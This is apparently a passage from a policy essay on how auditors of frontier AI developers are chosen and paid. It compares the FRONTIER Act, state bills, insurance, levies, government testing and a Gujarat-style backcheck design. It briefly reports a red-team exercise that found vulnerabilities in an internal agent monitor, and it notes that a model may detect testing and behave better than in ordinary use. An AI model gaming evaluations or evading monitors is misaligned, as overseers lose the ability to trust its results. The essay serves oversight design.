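Liability is also weaker for AI evaluators, since few precedents show when they would owe damages or to whom. Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the things auditing still needs. Without those rules, a lenient evaluator mainly risks losing its reputation.

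Reputation can keep auditors honest only if people eventually learn who was wrong. In finance they often learn it from a restatement or a bankruptcy. A verdict that catastrophic risk is low is much harder to refute. Suppose an evaluator puts the yearly risk from a developer's models at 1 percent when it is really 10 percent. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99 percent if the evaluator is right and 90 percent if it is wrong, so one such year barely helps to tell which is true. Ten such years in a row would be about 2.6 times as likely under the evaluator's figure as under the true one (0.99¹⁰ ÷ 0.90¹⁰), so the record would favor the wrong figure. A catastrophe would be strong evidence of a mistake, but it would come too late for the audit to help prevent it.

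Smaller failures can provide earlier evidence. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Such a test comes closer to a Gujarat backcheck than a written review does, because a second team can repeat an attack and see whether it gets past the monitor, though the developer must still give that team access.

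## Proposed payment and appointment rules for AI audits

Outside checks of frontier AI developers are still mostly voluntary. But California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Legislators have to decide who chooses the auditor and who pays, and the leading American proposals leave both to the developer.

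### Licensed verifiers that developers choose and pay

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the best-known proposal "regulatory markets". A government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, known as independent verification organisations, to check whether developers achieve them. Developers must hire a licensed verifier, but they can choose which one. The policy analyst Dean Ball supports a similar plan and likens it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critical essay in AI Frontiers.

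Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that tests written into law would soon be out of date. Competing verifiers could keep improving their tests, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which companies opt in, and those that pass earn public trust and more legal certainty. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by a member of Fathom, compares verification to crash-testing the product rather than auditing whether a company kept its word.

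But competition may not produce better tests if the customers mainly want to pass. New York's garages competed for drivers by being lenient, and a developer about to launch a model has a similar reason to prefer a lenient verifier. This conflict of interest is AI Frontiers' main objection. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) defends licensed verifiers by pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, but those companies do choose and pay the firm that decides, and AI developers would too.

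### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would require "large" developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks. A developer is "large" if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a licensed verifier, who would judge whether their safety measures were good enough and report at least every six months.

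The developer would choose both auditors. It could pay the yearly auditor but couldn't make the payment depend on the result, and neither the developer nor that auditor could have a financial interest in the other. For licensed verifiers, the bill says only that the developer must "retain" one, which implies paying it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules on verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest. The bill itself doesn't limit a verifier's income from one developer, require rotation or assign verifiers to developers, though the Under Secretary might be able to add some of these safeguards.

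Several of its terms are stronger than those METR has negotiated. The verifier would get the unredacted records it reasonably needs and would have to report any material limit on its access. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer could remove trade secrets or security details from the public version, but officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad. A developer that disliked its verifier could leave only by switching to another.

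The bill would still let developers shop for a favourable opinion. Each applicant for a verifier's licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. The overall standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which leaves a lot to judgement. A developer could compare the licensed verifiers' methods and choose the verifier whose methods its model was most likely to satisfy.

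The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, firms might refuse work that could bankrupt them. But this immunity removes most of the legal damages from DeAngelo's comparison and leaves the loss of the licence as the main threat. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

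Suppose a verifier has two clients, each worth $10 million in future profits, and a strict report creates a 50 percent chance of losing one of them. A strict report then costs it $5 million on average. If the verifier softens the report and the Under Secretary finds out, it loses its licence and both clients, worth $20 million. Softening the report therefore costs less on average unless the chance of discovery is above 25 percent. For a verifier with 50 such clients, that threshold falls to 1 percent. Because there are so few developers, the threat of losing a licence will deter verifiers only if the regulator often checks their findings.

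The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". This is the bill's closest equivalent to a Gujarat backcheck, but the bill doesn't make these checks mandatory or require a different verifier to do them.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers for catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so a state probably couldn't test a system of assigned auditors. Congress's audit agency would report every year on the verifiers' independence, but it would have no other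 arrangement for frontier developers in the United States to compare them with.

### Other laws and proposals

| Law or proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from federally licensed verifiers | Developer | In committee |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, from bodies the attorney general accredits | Developer | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Developer, from up to five approved verifiers | Not stated, but probably the developer | Law, starting in July 2027 |
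| EU code of practice | Developer | Probably the developer | In use, but voluntary |
| Anthropic's June policy | Developer | Government and industry would ensure funding | Proposal |

California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private organisation. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed this session but that similar proposals are likely to return. Legal protection gives companies a strong reason to volunteer for audits, but it also makes a lenient certificate much more valuable to them.

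Connecticut chose a weaker reward. Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) says that a company could use its certificate as evidence only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for the specific risk that the verifier had checked. The certificate would not help against the state, or if the company had behaved recklessly or misled the verifier. Applicants would propose their own definition of acceptable risk, so developers might look for an easy standard here too. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes the bill as law, and UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) lists a second act that also requires the pilot, which ends in June 2030.

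The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent assessments in certain situations, according to Tech Policy Press. Companies that sign the code appoint these evaluators themselves. The code excuses a company that searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant company little reason to search hard.

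In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed compulsory outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies as part of a broader plan for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for the government to be able to block dangerous training. Anthropic's earlier policy paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says developers should engage at least one qualified evaluator, while governments and industry ensure that evaluators have funding and access. Under that wording, either developers or a public fund could pay the evaluators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

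Massachusetts could act sooner than Congress. In July, its Senate passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill omits it. The two chambers were still negotiating in early December, and the bill will fail if they don't agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

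### Audits that insurers commission

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers instead. The idea resembles Joshua Ronen's plan for insurers to hire companies' auditors, except that developers could not opt out. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, also thinks that insurers, investors and large customers could push developers to hire auditors, Fortune reported in January 2026. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit from demand for audits.

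But many insurers are now excluding AI from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they lack the data on the frequency and size of AI-caused losses that they need to set prices.

Catastrophes are the hardest case because an insurer pays for losses only up to its policy limit. Suppose an extra $5 million of testing would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. Society would save an average of $100 million a year, but an insurer whose policy covered only $1 billion would save just $1 million and wouldn't pay for the tests. CSIS recommends a federal backstop for losses that private insurers can't absorb. This would make insurance easier to buy, but taxpayers would bear the largest losses and the insurer would still have little reason to look for the risks behind them. Insurers are better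 placed to commission audits of smaller, more frequent harms, where claims soon show whether the auditor was right.

### Levies and assigned auditors

A regulator or an industry body could also collect money from developers and appoint the auditors itself. A plan in Tech Policy Press would fund assessors independently, because many of them are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could fund audits the same way.

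Developers could easily afford the levy. Suppose a thorough audit costs $20 million a year. A developer in the bill's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so the levy would add roughly 0.6 percent to its costs.

Who runs the pool matters more. If developers controlled the industry body running it, they would regain, as a group, the power to choose their auditors. A regulator might prefer cheap or uncontroversial auditors. Auditors guaranteed work may also become careless, as critics said of South Korea's before 1984, so whoever runs the pool would have to drop firms that did poor work. The regulator would also need to fix the fee in advance, as in the Gujarat trial.

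### Government evaluators

Governments could do the testing themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine mostly American audit systems in fields such as aviation, finance and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Government bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where the information was sensitive and where a few companies dominated the market. Frontier AI has the last two features and may well have the first.

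Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that government staff take part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of government staff for this. Private auditors could check companies' management and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. Stein and colleagues compared how other industries arrange their audits, but they didn't measure whether the public audits were better.

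The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. But it also shows how government testing could fail. Under one proposed framework, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test each model before release but couldn't block it. The developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would let models through by default.

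Government evaluators don't depend on developers' fees, but they may face political pressure. A government that buys AI models for its own use, or wants its country's companies to lead the world, may not welcome a bad result.

### How well the evidence supports each safeguard

| Safeguard | Main supporting finding | Strength | What may not carry over to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting bans | The link between future consulting sales and earnings management disappeared after Sarbanes-Oxley | Weak, since most studies find little average harm from consulting | Free computing and access may matter more than consulting fees |
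| Revenue limits | Chinese auditors were lenient with important clients before 2001 | Mixed, since American auditors were, if anything, stricter with them | Specialist auditors could rarely meet the limit with so few developers |
| Rotation | Italian companies' accounts were most cautious in an auditor's last term | Moderate, but new auditors did worse work | Rotation is costly when few auditors are qualified |
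| Cooling-off periods | In experiments, people favoured whoever they worked for | Weak and indirect | Many qualified people have worked for developers, so long waits would shrink the supply |
| Assignment | The Gujarat package cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent | Strong for the package, but mixed for assignment alone in South Korea | A lottery needs several qualified auditors without conflicts |
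| Pooled fees | Gujarat again; S&P's bond ratings also rose after issuers began to pay | Strong for the package, moderate alone | An auditor could still depend on the developer for access |
| Backchecks | Gujarat again; recently checked firms were more accurate even where factories paid | Strong for the package, tentative alone | A second team must be able to repeat the test |

Most of these laws and proposals leave out the safeguards with the best evidence. Consulting bans and revenue limits are easier to copy from existing rules for accountants, but neither would have changed much in Gujarat, where factories had little business to offer auditors other than repeat audits.

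Rotation also needs a different timetable in AI. A ten-year limit would have little effect at companies that release several models a year, but a one-year limit would force new auditors to keep learning unfamiliar internal systems. With only three or four qualified firms, each would also soon return to a developer it had audited before, and a firm that expects to return has less freedom to be strict in the last year of its term.

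### Applying the Gujarat design to a model before release

Suppose a developer wants to release a model in six weeks and a regulator has licensed six testing teams. The regulator pays the team that tests the model a fixed fee from the levy. The fee covers computing as well as staff, so the team doesn't need free tokens from the developer. This part of the design transfers easily to AI audits.

The lottery is harder to run. One team advises the developer, another has just hired two of the developer's former staff, and two are busy with other models. That leaves two teams, so the developer would meet the same one about every second release. The lottery still helps, because the developer can't punish a strict team by hiring another. But the same people would keep working together, and the experiments on bias suggest that familiarity can influence judgement.

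Random assignment also exposes a developer's confidential information to more auditors. Suppose all six teams were free and the regulator drew two for each release, one to test the model and one to check the first team's work. After four releases, about five teams on average would have seen the developer's confidential information, and most of them would have seen its rivals' too. A developer that chose its own auditor might have shared its information with only one team. This is a good argument for having government staff with security clearances handle the most sensitive tests.

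The next step is the backcheck, in which a second team repeats the first team's test, but the two results can differ by chance. Suppose the first team asks the model 40 times to carry out a harmful task and it succeeds 4 times, while the second team makes the same number of attempts and it succeeds 8 times. Even if both teams did the same honest work, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. With 400 attempts each, the same gap in success rates would almost certainly be real, but the test would cost about ten times as much.

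A real gap between the two teams' results still might not mean that the first team was dishonest, because the second team may have written better instructions or given the model better tools. The regulator could therefore ask the second team for two separate checks. The team would first rerun the original tests with the same settings, which would expose invented or selectively reported results. It would then look for dangers using its own methods, which would show what the first team had missed. The regulator could fairly tie pay to the first check but not the second, because a bonus for agreement would discourage teams from trying anything new.

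Gujarat's inspectors arrived unannounced, but a developer that runs the model on its own computers would notice a second team testing it. The developer could also change the model or its safeguards between the two tests. Keeping a frozen copy on a government computer would solve both problems, but it would also create another place where the model could be stolen.

Two teams can agree and both be wrong. An AI model, unlike a factory chimney, may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The second team would then confirm the first team's reassuring result.

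The regulator also has to act on what the teams find. Gujarat's factories cut pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could restrict a model only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, so an honest report of a less urgent danger might not delay a release.

### The case for letting developers pay

Defenders of developer payment can argue that it makes expertise easier to obtain. Much of the knowledge needed for these audits is in private organisations, and Brundage and colleagues want a private auditing industry partly so that safety doesn't depend entirely on governments' skill and capacity. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. A developer can hire a team with a promising new method straight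 away, while a regulator may have to run a tender first.

A slow audit system can hurt safety as well as profit, because it may let models through untested or encourage developers to fight the whole requirement. Assigning auditors works best where audits are compulsory, because in a voluntary scheme like Connecticut's, developers might stay out if they couldn't choose the verifier.

The need for developers' money is a weaker argument for letting them choose the auditor. They have the money, and it's reasonable to charge them for risks they create, but a levy could do that without giving them the choice.

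Defenders can also cite studies of financial auditors, which found that non-audit fees did little harm on average and that American auditors were not softer on their most important clients. But almost all these studies compare client-paid auditors with each other, so they would miss a bias they all share. Under the FRONTIER Act, AI verifiers would also have vaguer standards, less liability and fewer possible clients than those auditors had.
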